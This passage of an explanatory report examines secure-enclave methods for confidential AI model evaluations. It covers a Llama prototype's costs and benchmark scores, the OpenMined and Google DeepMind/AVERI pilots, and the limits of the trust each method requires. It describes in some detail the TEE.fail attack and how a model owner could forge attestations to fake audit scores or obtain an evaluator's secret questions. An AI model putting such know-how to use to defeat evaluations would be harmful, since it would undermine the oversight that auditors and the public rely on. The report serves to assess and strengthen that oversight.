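5. An attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
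6. Customers use the model in another enclave, which stops if the weights don't match the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The team built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a public Meta model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors and no GPU. The tests used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (summarizing articles) and ToxicChat (provoking toxic replies). The table compares the enclave with three unprotected machines.

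| | Enclave | Same number of cores | Same hourly price | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The model ran only about 10% slower in the enclave than on the same number of unprotected cores, but the enclave needed a larger machine, which doubled the cost. Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU comes from running a language model on ordinary processors. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for unprotected processors.

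The prototype produces about 110 tokens a minute, no faster than one of the best zero-knowledge provers for generated text. GPUs that support enclaves should be faster. Schnabl and colleagues expect perhaps a fivefold overhead with such a GPU, while Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for its H100. The prototype would take about three days to generate a thousand answers of 500 tokens each. A GPU as fast as the one in the table would take about 43 minutes with a 5% slowdown.

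### What an outsider can check

Anyone can verify the signature on a published result, rebuild the enclave's basic software from source and compare the hashes. If the hardware is sound, the result came from the committed weights. This rules out a relay, as a zero-knowledge proof does. Two results with the same hashes for the questions and marking program also come from the same test, so two secret models can be compared fairly.

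Outsiders can't read the questions or the marking program, though. If the program contained an error like the ones in Google's checking program, the score would be wrong even though the attestation was valid. The auditor could reduce this risk by publishing the marking program and keeping only the questions secret.

Compression is another difficulty, because the attestation from step 2 shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the uncompressed one, partly because it also had less room for text. The audit result is therefore only an approximation for a customer who uses the full model.

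### The pilots with Anthropic and Google

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between two organisations, which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's private questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to transfer the files and compute the result. The trial was not designed to hide the model's architecture.

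*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's model and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. These prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

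In AVERI's test, the enclave released the model's answers rather than only a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and marked them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not how well the model performed. AVERI says it took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

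Neither pilot tested an unreleased model or a company's most capable one. Flash-Lite, which Google calls "frontier class", was the cheapest model in its family, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview from more than a year before the trial. The largest models need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model.

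### Where Google remained in the chain of trust

Each party normally reads all the code before sending its secrets, but here both also had code they might want to hide. OpenMined's software lets them black out parts of it if those parts call only functions on an approved list. Since none of these functions can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either.

The Google trial fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

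- Gemini depended on Google's own functions, which would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI accepted code that it could not fully inspect.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build requires private signing keys.
- Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report.

The claim that Google "cannot see" AVERI's prompts is too strong. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. But in this trial the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model and was the party AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The enclave protects well against accidents, such as test prompts ending up in training data. It protects much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts, although nothing suggests that Google made one.

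### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in Intel and AMD server chips. According to SecurityWeek, they recorded encrypted traffic with a small device placed between a server's processor and memory. SC Media attributes the weakness to deterministic encryption, which turns the same data in the same place into the same encrypted text every time. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted secret attestation keys even from fully updated machines that counted as trusted.

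Someone who has such a key can produce a validly signed attestation for a program that never ran in an enclave. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. A dishonest owner could use a forged attestation to certify an invented score or to trick an evaluator into sending its questions to an unprotected machine.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), must also compromise the core of its operating system. Schneier describes the attack as cheap and says it takes three minutes. The device costs $1,000, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on an older type of memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix.

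An ordinary cloud customer can't reach the hardware, but a model's owner can if the test runs in its own data centre. Even without access to the machine the evaluator expects to use, the owner could extract a key from another server it owns and sign with that, unless the evaluator checks which machine produced the signature. Testing in a third party's data centre would be safer, but the evaluator would have to trust the staff there. Ansari concludes that none of the 20 oversight methods in *Beyond Training* is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

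Attackers don't always need physical access. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in an enclave system that WhatsApp built for AI features. The system loaded some configuration files after the software had been hashed, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to load malicious code without changing the attestation. Unmitigated Risk's timeline also lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025, which allowed attackers to load malicious firmware onto AMD chips.

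### The trust required, compared with a zero-knowledge proof

The table shows what someone has to trust before believing a score.

| Assumption | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker is honest and protects its signing keys | Not needed | Needed |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine | Not needed | Needed |
| The evaluation program is correct | Needed | Needed |
| The cryptography holds | Needed | Needed |

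A zero-knowledge proof is sound whatever the prover does to its own computer. Cryptographers can estimate how many steps a forgery would take, as Liang and colleagues did. No comparable calculation exists for an enclave, and TEE.fail showed that someone with cheap equipment can forge an enclave's attestations.

The weights are also at greater risk than with a zero-knowledge proof. The owner can keep the weights on its own machines while making the proof, but an enclave may be in someone else's building. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that used encrypted data to extract a model's weights.

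Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that anyone who trusts at least one maker could accept the result. But every enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so breaking one would expose both.

### Reusing the questions

The main advantage for evaluators is that they don't have to replace their questions after every audit. If an enclave works as intended, the evaluator can give the same questions to next year's model and compare the scores directly. Evaluators could also use questions they are not allowed to share, such as the tests containing classified data that *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

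A score by itself reveals very little about the questions. A test with 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, has 1,001 possible scores, so one run gives the owner at most about 10 bits of information. A 100-word question contains about 500 bits by Shannon's estimate. Repeated attempts could still inflate the score, but the evaluator supplies the questions for every run and so can count the runs.

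The evaluator might not notice if someone broke into the enclave and copied the questions, and would then keep using a test that the owner had seen. It could check for this by adding some new questions each time and seeing whether the model does noticeably worse on them. Feedback can also reveal questions. If the evaluator wants the owner to fix a dangerous answer, it has to describe what went wrong, and any prompt it quotes is no longer secret.
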